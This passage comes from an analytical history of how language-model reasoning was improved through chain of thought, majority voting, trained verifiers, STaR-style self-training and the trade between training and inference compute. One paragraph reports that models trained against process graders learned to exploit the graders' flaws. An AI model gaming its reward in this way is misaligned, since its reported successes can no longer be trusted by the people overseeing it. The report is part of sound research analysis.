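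The paper's gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, is less trustworthy than its gain on GSM8K because it depended on the phrase that asked for the answer. With one phrase, writing out steps raised the StrategyQA score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with another it lowered the score from 54.3% to 52.3%. The GSM8K gain held with both phrases, since the score without steps was never above 12.5%. Kojima and colleagues found no improvement on common-sense questions.

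In December 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* listed several variants of chain-of-thought prompting, including one for science questions with pictures.

### Voting over many attempts

A language model writes the same solution every time if it always picks the most probable next token, but it can reach an answer by different routes if it picks at random according to the probabilities. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used this variation to spend more computation on a question without further training. Its method, self-consistency, has three steps.

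1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Draw many solutions at random.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the most common final answer.

Majority voting improved the results of all four models tested. Kojima and colleagues quote the result for the largest PaLM model, whose score on GSM8K rose from 56.9% to 74.4%. In their own test with "Let's think step by step" and no examples, voting raised the same model's score from 43.0% to 70.1%.

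Majority voting helps when a model's wrong answers are scattered, but hurts when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. In one problem from the chain-of-thought paper, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The right answer is 8 pieces, but the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. Suppose a model attempts this problem ten times. If four attempts give 8 and the other six give six different wrong answers, 8 wins the vote. If four give 8, five give 24 and one gives something else, 24 wins. In both cases, a single attempt has a 40% chance of being right.

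More attempts strengthen this effect. The next table shows the chance that a vote is right for a question that the model gets right on 60% of attempts and for one that it gets right on 40%, assuming that only two answers come up for each question.

| Attempts | Question with 60% right | Question with 40% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |
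| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question would average 50% however many attempts the model made. Scores on real tests improve with more attempts because wrong answers to a numerical problem are usually scattered, so the right answer can be the most common one even when it comes up less than half the time. But the score can't rise above the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most frequent one. Once there are enough attempts to identify the most frequent answer reliably, further attempts add nothing.

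### Minerva

Minerva hit this ceiling in June 2022. Google built it by further training PaLM on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics (Lewkowycz et al., *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). They tested it on MATH, a collection of American school competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. The model wrote out its solutions without a calculator. It scored 33.6% with one attempt and 50.3% with voting, both far higher than forecasters had expected a year earlier.

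The benefit of voting levelled off before 100 samples, so the right answer must have been Minerva's most common one on only about half of the problems. More votes could not help on the rest, though a good enough verifier might have picked out a right answer that appeared only a few times.

The result strongly supported writing out steps, but only part of the gain came from inference compute. PaLM had solved fewer than one in ten of these problems before the extra training, so that training contributed more than the vote did. A reader in mid-2022 could reasonably have expected the next gains to come from better mathematical data.

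### Why written steps help

Nye and colleagues had offered an explanation based on how language models compute. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens, but not the results of the layers above it. GPT-3 can therefore carry out at most 96 layers of work in sequence before it produces the next token, however hard the question. Making the layers wider lets a model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't add steps to the sequence.

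Writing out the steps removes this limit. The top layer's output determines the next token, which then enters the model again at the bottom layer. The worked answer about Roger's tennis balls has about 25 words and symbols. If each were one token, a model with 96 layers could apply up to 2,400 layers (25 × 96) in sequence while writing it. The text also serves as a memory. And because each step produces a definite digit or word, small inaccuracies have less chance to build up inside the model.

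This account fits the experiment with the dots. Each dot gives the model another pass through its layers, but the dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. The dots therefore add computation without lengthening the longest chain of dependent steps. Still, nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots, so its failure is weak evidence about what a trained model could do with them.

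The limit on serial work can't fully explain why writing out steps helps. Many school problems need only a handful of operations, which might well fit into a hundred layers. Small models also gain just as much serial computation from writing, relative to their depth, yet their scores got worse. Steps help when the model gets most of them right. They probably also help because models train on a lot of text in which people work through problems, which makes each small step easier to predict than the final answer. However, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scratchpads preserve intermediate results without checking the move from one to the next, and that they can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

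In 2023 two theoretical papers proved versions of the serial argument. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng and colleagues studied tasks such as evaluating arithmetic expressions. They proved that a transformer of constant size can solve these tasks if it writes out the steps. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers answers directly, its size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, assuming a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is true.

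Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of steps affects what an idealised transformer can compute. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple computer with a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

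These results make claim 2 more plausible because they show that longer chains extend what a model can do in principle. They prove only that suitable values for the network's parameters exist, and training may never find them. Feng and colleagues did train transformers that solved their tasks step by step, but they supplied correct steps to imitate, as Nye and colleagues had. For o1, the open question was whether a model could find useful steps by itself, guided only by whether its answers were right. The proofs also don't show how much a tenfold longer chain would improve accuracy on a real problem, and they came too late for a forecaster in 2022 to use.

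### Where the claims stood at the end of 2022

Claim 1 was well established for large models on multi-step problems. Several teams had confirmed it on models from different companies, and anyone with access to GPT-3 could check it in a minute.

There was much less evidence for claim 2. The worked answer about Roger is only about six times as long as "The answer is 11", so these experiments hardly tested long chains. Voting used far more computation, but it stopped helping within two orders of magnitude. None of the experiments tested claim 3 directly, since none trained a model on reasoning it had written itself.

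The evidence on claim 4 was mixed. A single stream of text had produced the large gains on GSM8K, but the best scores came from majority voting across separate attempts, which added about 17 points both for PaLM on GSM8K and for Minerva on MATH. A forecaster extrapolating from this would have expected more elaborate ways of generating and comparing attempts. The results on sport and word problems gave claim 5 some support, although the gains were largest in mathematics and nearly vanished on some common-sense questions. Only seven months separated the scratchpad paper's ten-digit sums from Minerva's competition problems, which was a reason to take early dates for claim 6 seriously.

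## Grading and training on written reasoning, 2021–2023

A good prompt brings out reasoning that a model can already do, but does not change the model. From late 2021, researchers tried to improve the reasoning through training. Some trained a second model to grade written solutions, while others trained a model on only those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. These experiments are the main early evidence for claim 3, that training a model on its own checked reasoning improves it, and for claim 4, that this works without an outside search program or a grader for individual steps.

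### A grader for a hundred attempts

In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, the set of school word problems on which Google later tested chain-of-thought prompting, with the paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They first tried ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task, in this case about 7,500 problems with solutions written by people. Larger versions of GPT-3 did better, but if that trend continued, a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3.

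Cobbe and colleagues thought the trouble was that language models write one token after another with "no mechanism to correct" their errors, so one wrong step ruins a solution. They therefore let the model make many attempts and trained a verifier to choose among them.

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, by going through the training problems twice. With more training its attempts become too similar.
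2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
3. Train a copy of the generator, the verifier, on the labelled solutions. After every token, it estimates the probability that the solution is right.

For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score from the verifier.

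A generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, so adding the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. This approach saved computation in training but used more at inference. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, writing and grading 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much as writing one with the large model.

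With the small models, accuracy rose up to 400 attempts per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large enough set of attempts will include wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is wrong but gets a nearly perfect score. The chance that a set contains such a solution is about 10% with 100 attempts, 33% with 400, and 96% with 3,200. Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions reduced the problem, and with 3,200 attempts, a vote among about 30 of them worked best.

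The verifier may not have checked the reasoning very closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues inferred from this that the verifier often relied on rather coarse cues.

### Learning from one's own right answers

In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), which trains a model on its own correct solutions. The method needs a few worked examples, typically ten, and a large set of problems with answers but no written solutions.

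1. Show the model the worked examples, and have it write a rationale and an answer for every problem.
2. Keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem it got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and have it write a new rationale. If the new solution reaches the right answer, keep it and remove the hint from the problem.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the solutions kept.
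5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model writing the solutions, until accuracy stops improving.

The method adapted expert iteration, the loop Anthony and colleagues had used for Hex, by replacing tree search with a check of the final answer. One round with three toy problems might look like this.

| Problem | First attempt | Attempt with the hint | Kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are in 4 boxes? | 4 × 6 = 24 (right) | Not needed | The first attempt |
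| Ann has 10 sweets and gives 3 to each of 2 friends. How many are left? | 10 − 3 = 7 (wrong) | 2 × 3 = 6 and 10 − 6 = 4 (right) | The second attempt, without the hint |
| A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? | 9:40 + 45 minutes = 10:25 (wrong) | 85 minutes is 1 hour 15, so 10:55 (wrong) | Nothing |

The model then trains on the solutions to the problems about eggs and sweets. It learns nothing from the train problem in this round, but what it learns from the others may help it solve that problem in the next.

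### Why this is nearly reinforcement learning

No step in this loop looks like learning by trial and reward, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates a policy gradient, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Take a single problem. The model writes a text t, consisting of a rationale and an answer, with probability p(t). The reward R(t) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is the chance of getting the problem right:

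J = Σ p(t) R(t)

The sum covers every text the model could write. To increase J, training has to change the model's parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇J, which is Σ R(t) ∇p(t). Nobody can add up all possible texts, but ∇p(t) equals p(t) ∇log p(t), so

∇J = Σ p(t) R(t) ∇log p(t)

This is the average of R(t) ∇log p(t) over the texts that the model writes, so we can estimate it from a sample. Fine-tuning on a text also moves the parameters along ∇log p(t), the direction that makes the text more probable. Wrong solutions have a reward of 0 and add nothing to the sum, so fine-tuning only on the right ones follows an estimate of the policy gradient.

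In the toy round, the rewards for the first attempts are 1, 0 and 0, so only the solution about eggs contributes. The hint adds the solution about sweets, but this departs from the formula because the model wrote that text in response to a different prompt. STaR also departs from the formula by using only the model's most probable solution to each problem instead of a random sample, and by training on the same batch many times before the model writes new solutions. Unlike STaR, DeepSeek's later method also learned from the wrong attempts.

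The formula also shows why the starting model matters so much. Suppose one adjustable number controls the chance p of solving a problem, through an S-shaped logistic curve. The gradient is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 0 when it never succeeds. Many later developers chose their training problems for this reason, and a common practice, according to Lambert's 2026 course notes, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, is to keep those that the model solves in roughly 20% to 80% of attempts. Zelikman and colleagues ran into the problem of a low success rate when they tried GPT-2, which was too weak to start the loop even on addition.

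### What STaR achieved

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz about everyday situations. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
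| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | not tested |

On the quiz, STaR brought GPT-J level with a model 30 times larger. Two thirds of the gain over prompting came from training on the quiz itself, since fine-tuning on answers alone raised the score to 60.0%. On addition problems with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written steps. Before training, the prompted model got less than 1% of two-digit sums right.

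GSM8K was the more demanding test, and STaR solved only about one in nine of its problems. The previous autumn, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had tested a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. It scored 5.2% when trained on bare answers, so it was about as strong as GPT-J, but 20.6% when trained on solutions written by people. At this size, a model's own reasoning seems to have been about half as useful for training as human reasoning, so anyone who could afford human solutions had little reason to prefer STaR.

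Another problem was that the filter kept bad reasoning whenever the model guessed the right answer, which would happen one time in five on a quiz with five options. Some of GPT-J's rationales just asserted that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option had it. Sampling more varied solutions made this problem worse. In arithmetic, the steps eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

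The loop did not make the reasoning longer either. When GPT-J's solutions to GSM8K problems differed in length from the human ones, they usually had fewer steps.

### Larger models

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (October 2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues tried a similar method on a model with 540 billion parameters, without any correct answers to check against. The model wrote many solutions to each question, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct and trained the model on the solutions that reached it. Its GSM8K score rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Majority voting had already given the largest PaLM a score of 74.4%, so the training appears to have raised the score beyond what voting alone could achieve.

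Scores also rose on three tests outside mathematics, from 78.2% to 83.0% on questions about a passage of text, from 90.0% to 94.4% on elementary science, and from 63.4% to 67.9% on judging whether one statement follows from another. These modest gains of four or five points gave claim 5 some early support. The method's weakness is that when the most common answer is wrong, the model trains on the mistake.

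A month later, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) ran STaR's loop, without the hints, on a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem in each of five rounds. It was given only five worked solutions, in its prompt, and just the final answers to the other training problems. With a single attempt per test problem, its GSM8K score rose from 45.7% to 63.6%, compared with 58.9% when the same model was trained on the human solutions instead. With voting over 96 attempts, the two methods were nearly equal, at 76.5% for the loop and 77.7% for training on human solutions.

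This result deserved more attention than STaR's own scores. The same basic method scored 10.7% with GPT-J and 63.6% with a larger, better-trained model, where it no longer had a disadvantage compared with human solutions.

In December 2023, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Beyond Human Data*, which applied a version of the loop called ReST-EM to PaLM 2 models on the competition problems of MATH. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions per problem, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on up to ten correct ones. Scores rose by 5.9 points for a small PaLM 2 and 6.3 for a large one. Training on the models' own solutions beat training on human solutions by a wide margin, and it still did better when the researchers allowed only one solution per problem from each source. They suggested that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would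 write itself.

Singh and colleagues sampled solutions at random, although this had hurt STaR's results. They decided against hints, which had helped STaR, because in their trials hints produced many solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. The two teams used very different models and problems. A stronger model's random attempts are probably sound more often, so checking only the final answer lets through fewer solutions with bad reasoning.

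Their results also gave readers reason to doubt that more rounds would keep helping. The large model reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the scores worse. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since they had only 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems for training. That was plausible, but from the scores alone, a reader at the end of 2023 could just as well have concluded that the loop stops producing gains after two or three rounds.

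### Right answers from wrong steps

The DeepMind experiment was meant mainly to compare grading by outcome with grading by process. Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the solution still contained a wrong step. In one of their examples, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every 2 days. It correctly answers 12, but in its solution it writes that there are "2 days in a day".

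For process supervision, people marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The table shows the main results in per cent, and lower is better. Each system made 96 attempts at each problem. Systems with a grader weighted the votes for each answer by the grader's scores.

| Training of the model | Choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
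|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process grader | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then solutions picked by an outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then steps picked by a process grader | Process grader | 12.9 | 3.8 |

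The expensive step labels made little difference to the accuracy of final answers. They made more difference to the soundness of the reasoning, but an outcome grader did nearly as well. The figures for wrong steps are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if it counted only mistakes that both raters marked, and 31.7% if it counted mistakes that either rater marked.

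The outcome grader had also learned to judge individual steps, though nobody had trained it to do so. Its judgements of steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the right-or-wrong labels from its own training only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. They cautioned that this may hold only for mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

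Early in the project, the researchers used a grader to choose among candidates after every step instead of after whole solutions, which is closer to how a game program searches. This raised the share of wrong answers by one to two percentage points, a smaller finding that bears directly on claim 4.

### 800,000 step labels

OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in May 2023, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), using GPT-4 before its training as a chat assistant and the harder problems of MATH. People marked about 800,000 steps as good, bad or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. This was roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had collected. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process grader.

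They trained a process grader on these labels, and an outcome grader on 100 solutions per problem that a program had marked by checking their final answers. GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each grader selected the solution it scored highest. The process grader's selection was correct on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome grader and 69.6% for majority voting. Minerva had set the record a year earlier at 50.3%.

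The process grader's advantage also widened as the number of attempts increased, and the grader could still pick out good solutions from more than a thousand attempts. This was more encouraging for claim 2 than the 2021 result, in which accuracy began to fall after 400 attempts.

The two graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on small models, using the large process grader in place of human labellers. When both methods learned from the same solutions, process supervision did better than outcome supervision at every amount of data. It also scored higher on 234 questions from recent American school examinations in science and mathematics, with 72.9% against 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for voting. On the calculus, chemistry and physics papers, the outcome grader did worse than voting.

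All these scores measure how well a grader selects among solutions by a fixed generator. Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator by reinforcement learning. They called that "a natural next step" and deliberately left it for later work. They had fine-tuned the generator on its own correct solutions, as in a single round of STaR without hints, but only so that it would put each step on a new line. The 78.2% therefore does not measure how much a model could improve by learning from such a grader.

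### How much of the recipe was public by mid-2023

By mid-2023, claim 3 was true in a modest form. Several teams had improved a model's answers by training it on its own written reasoning. The largest model trained this way had 540 billion parameters, and the largest trained against known correct answers had 70 billion. GSM8K scores rose by about 8 points for GPT-J, 8 for Google's largest model and 18 for DeepMind's. The link to reinforcement learning, including the formula, had been in print since March 2022.

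None of these gains is comparable to the 62 points that DeepSeek's model later gained on the AIME competition. In the earlier loops, the model wrote a new batch of solutions before each round of training, whereas DeepSeek updated its model continually as it produced new solutions. Singh and colleagues explained that researchers avoided continual updating because it requires fresh solutions throughout training, which takes a lot of computation when the model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

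The solutions were also short. Cobbe and colleagues capped theirs at 400 tokens, while developers using o1-preview had to allow for about 25,000. No one had shown that rewarding right answers would make a model write more, or go back and correct itself, and GPT-J's tendency to skip steps was evidence against this. A forecaster in mid-2023 should have been nearly certain that this kind of training helps, but it was still unclear whether it would help enough to create a new kind of model.

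On claim 4, the published results were mostly misleading. Every record in these papers depended on generating dozens or hundreds of solutions and choosing among them. DeepMind's best system got 12.7% of its answers wrong with 96 attempts and a grader, but 31.2% with one attempt. The most prominent paper, from OpenAI, found that grading steps worked clearly better than grading answers. The obvious prediction was that OpenAI would next train a model against its step grader.

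There was already reason to hesitate before training a model on a grader's scores. If a grader wrongly accepts even one solution in a thousand, training will tend to find and reinforce that solution. The drop after 400 attempts was an early sign of this in 2021. *VeriGate* (2026) cites later work in which models trained directly on the scores of process graders learned to exploit the graders' flaws, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness in any grader that is itself a trained model. A program that compares the final answer with the known one is much harder to fool, although it can still reward a lucky guess.

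The second reason is that scoring each step can penalize a model for mistakes it corrects, while rewarding the final answer does not. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was right. If a solution has ten steps and each gets 98%, its score is 82%. If one of the ten is a false start that gets 10%, the score drops to 8%, even if the model corrects the mistake in the next line and reaches the right answer. A model trained to raise this score would learn to avoid false starts, and so would not develop the habit OpenAI later described in o1 of trying an idea and dropping it.

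In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a public talk at OpenAI in July 2023, Lightman (2023) attributed part of the process grader's advantage to right answers with wrong reasoning, which mislead an outcome grader, and the rest to more detailed feedback. He added that a lot more data might close the second part of the gap. On problems with known answers, a program can label the final answers at almost no cost, for as many attempts as the model can write.

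## The 2023 estimate of how far thinking time can replace training

By the summer of 2023, researchers had measured the benefit of extra thinking time for several techniques, but in different units. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, put these measurements on a common scale for Epoch AI. They estimated how much extra inference compute makes up for a given reduction in training compute at equal performance. Anyone trying to quantify claim 2, that more inference compute keeps improving accuracy, would naturally have started with this paper.

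| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The estimate for most language tasks excludes tasks that need particular facts or narrow skills, such as rhyming. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the very large trades between training and inference compute only in programming and formal mathematics. They also expected the trade to work in reverse, with developers using 10 to 100 times more training compute to cut inference compute to a tenth.

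### Curves from Hex, programming and mathematics

For the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiments by Jones, and fitted this formula:

Elo = E + σ(log C) + σ(log M)

C is the training compute, M is the number of positions searched per move, and each σ is an S-shaped curve with its own parameters. Because the two curves add, more search can make up for less training until the search curve flattens. Among weak players, it took about 40 times more search to replace 10 times more training, but among strong players, about 13 times more search replaced 40 times more training. Close to perfect play, search and training could no longer be substituted for each other, because training alone could not get a player that far.

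The programming data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. AlphaCode generates up to a million programs for one problem and submits only ten (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*).

1. The model writes half of the programs in Python and half in C++. Its prompts include random difficulty ratings and topic labels, to make the attempts more varied.
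2. The system runs every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discards those that fail, which is about 99% of them.
3. A second model invents further test inputs. The system groups programs that give the same outputs on these inputs.
4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

Li and colleagues scored the system in two ways. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, its chance of at least one success is

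1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

or 0.1% for one attempt and 63% for 1,000. The other measure, n@k, allows the system to make k attempts but submit only n of them. Suppose that one program in 1,000 is right, and that 20 programs pass the example tests, including the right one. Pass@1,000 counts the problem as solved. For 10@1,000, a system that picks ten of the 20 at random has a 50% chance. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, it picks ten from 200 programs of which ten are right, and its chance is 41%. More attempts therefore help mainly on problems where a smaller number would have found nothing, unless the selection also improves.

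AlphaCode's largest model, with 41 billion parameters, solved 21.0% of the validation problems with 1,000 attempts per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million, always with ten submissions. This was the best evidence for claim 2 outside games, since accuracy was still rising after a thousandfold increase in attempts. But the last tenfold increase added less than half as much as the one before, and Li and colleagues warned that the compute needed for further gains quickly becomes prohibitive. Larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase in attempts.

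Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to these results and found that with ten submissions, extra inference compute could replace at most ten times more training, which took about 28 times more inference. With unlimited submissions and accuracy close to perfect, a millionfold increase in inference could replace 10,000 times more training. They had little confidence in that last figure because it relied on extrapolating the curve over twice the range of the data.

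Their other reason for caution was Minerva, Google's mathematics model. They read its results as showing that even pass@k levels off. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Google's paper on Minerva, had described pass@k as continuing to improve while majority voting saturated. Both descriptions can be fair, because pass@k can't exceed 100% and has to flatten as it gets close. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% with voting, but at least one of 256 attempts had the right answer on 84.5% of the problems. Google's researchers put that figure above 68% after allowing for right answers with wrong reasoning. The model could therefore find a sound solution that voting did not select on at least about a quarter of the problems. A better verifier or reinforcement learning could have used those solutions.

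### GPT-4 with a hundred times more inference

If a GPT-4-class model normally answers a question in 200 tokens, a user who pays for 100 times as much computation can get 20,000 tokens, either as one long answer or as 100 short ones. OpenAI later recommended a similar allowance for o1-preview's hidden tokens.

The 2023 estimates imply that, on most language tasks, extra thinking time should make the model perform like one with about ten times more training. On sequential reasoning, the figure is between 20 and 100 times if thinking time replaces training at a constant rate across the whole range. Villalobos and Atkinson put the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at roughly 100 times, leaving aside better algorithms, so the top of that range equals a full model generation. They concluded that GPT-4 could already match, on some tasks, a model larger than any in existence. When answers are easy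 to check, a hundredfold increase in thinking time is equivalent to only 10 to 40 times more training, but the gains continue for several more orders of magnitude.

Two later experiments with GPT-4o give some idea of how this worked in practice. Redwood Research used it on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each puzzle. The experimenter took the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their output, and had it make about 3,000 attempts to fix them. The system then chose its answers by a vote among the programs that reproduced the examples. It scored 50%, a record at the time, using nearly four orders of magnitude more attempts than a single try. Checking the programs was easy because a computer could run each one on the examples.

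The other experiment had no such check. Researchers at Epoch AI tried to match o1-preview on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, by having GPT-4o generate many tokens through revisions and majority voting. The Decoder, reporting on the attempt, concluded that o1-preview's better performance was probably not due to step-by-step writing alone. A forecaster who expected the methods already used with GPT-4 to produce the whole gain on such questions would have been too optimistic.

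Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. For early reasoning models, the figure was around ten times on GPQA, the MATH problems and a mock AIME. That agrees with the 2023 estimate for ordinary language tasks and is lower than the one for sequential reasoning. The comparison is not a clean test of the 2023 estimates, because they assumed techniques that anyone could apply to a finished model, whereas o1 had new training as well as longer chains of thought.

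### The missing curve

Villalobos and Atkinson's summary of the evidence included chain of thought, the technique that became o1, but listed the size of its tradeoff between training and inference compute as "NA". They found little data on how it improved with more inference compute. They also treated it as something people either use or don't, so there was no quantity to plot.

This was a reasonable account of prompting in 2023, when nobody had a reliable way to make a model write a much longer chain that was also more accurate. But the table treats the chain as either on or off, so it doesn't cover a model trained to write a hundred times more. In September 2024, OpenAI published a curve showing how accuracy changes with inference compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes o1's accuracy on the AIME as rising at a constant rate with the logarithm of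 that compute.

The omission also weakens the estimate most relevant to o1, the one for sequential reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson had no curve for sequential reasoning tasks in language. They seem to have reached the figure of 100 by judging how far different techniques could combine. In Hex, the gains from two techniques nearly added up, but Villalobos and Atkinson thought this was a special case. They noted that existing models used little inference compute for chain of thought, so an attentive reader could see there was room to use more.

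### Searching over thoughts

The closest thing they found to a curve for written reasoning came from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which was then two months old. *Tree of Thoughts* had GPT-4 explore several lines of reasoning and drop the bad ones. Its main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search goes like this.

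1. GPT-4 proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. For each step, GPT-4 judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times to reduce noise.
3. An ordinary program keeps the five best candidates and discards the rest.
4. The process repeats from each survivor. From 4, 4 and 10, one continuation is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

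GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with this search. About 60% of the ordinary chains had failed after the first step. Voting over 100 chains solved 9%. Using a perfect checker to pick the best of 100 chains solved 49%, even though the chains used more tokens per game than the search (6,700 against 5,500). The way a model used its inference compute therefore mattered as much as the amount.

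The gains were far smaller on less contrived tasks. A simpler version of the search raised GPT-4's score on 100 school word problems from 86% to 90%, and on yes-or-no questions from 82% to 83%. The method also needed a capable model. With GPT-3.5 it solved only 19% of the games. It solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, but only 31% with the roles reversed, so using the stronger model mattered more for proposing steps than for judging them. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) later also reported that larger models are better mainly at proposing steps.

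Yao and colleagues varied the number of candidates kept from one to five, and Villalobos and Atkinson observed that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps examined. The pattern resembled what they had seen for Hex and AlphaCode, but it came from five settings on one puzzle. It was also evidence against claim 4, that a single stream of text is enough, because a program outside the model managed the search and a person had to decide what counted as one step. Yao and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models to deliberate over choices in this way, but left that for others to try.

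### Who would get the stronger versions

Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to build more capable versions of their models that used more inference compute, but predicted that, for economic reasons, these "won't be available at scale". Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, while producing one token takes about 3 × 10^11. An extra 20,000 tokens of thinking takes 6 × 10^15 operations, or one fifty-millionth of the training. Training the model with ten times as much compute would take an extra 2.7 × 10^24 operations, as much as the extra thinking for 450 million questions. In their illustration, 300 million people ask a question every day, so a service that popular would pass 450 million questions on the second day.

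Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later turned this into a general rule. Let T be a company's total training compute and I its total inference compute, and suppose that α orders of magnitude more inference can replace β orders of magnitude of training. Moving a small distance t along this exchange changes the total to

10^(−βt) T + 10^(αt) I

The total is lowest when αI = βT. With an even exchange, the company should spend the same on both. If it spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, it can move to 10 and 10 and cut the total from 101 to 20 without losing performance. A company whose users want a lot of thinking should therefore put more into training, as long as the exchange still holds.

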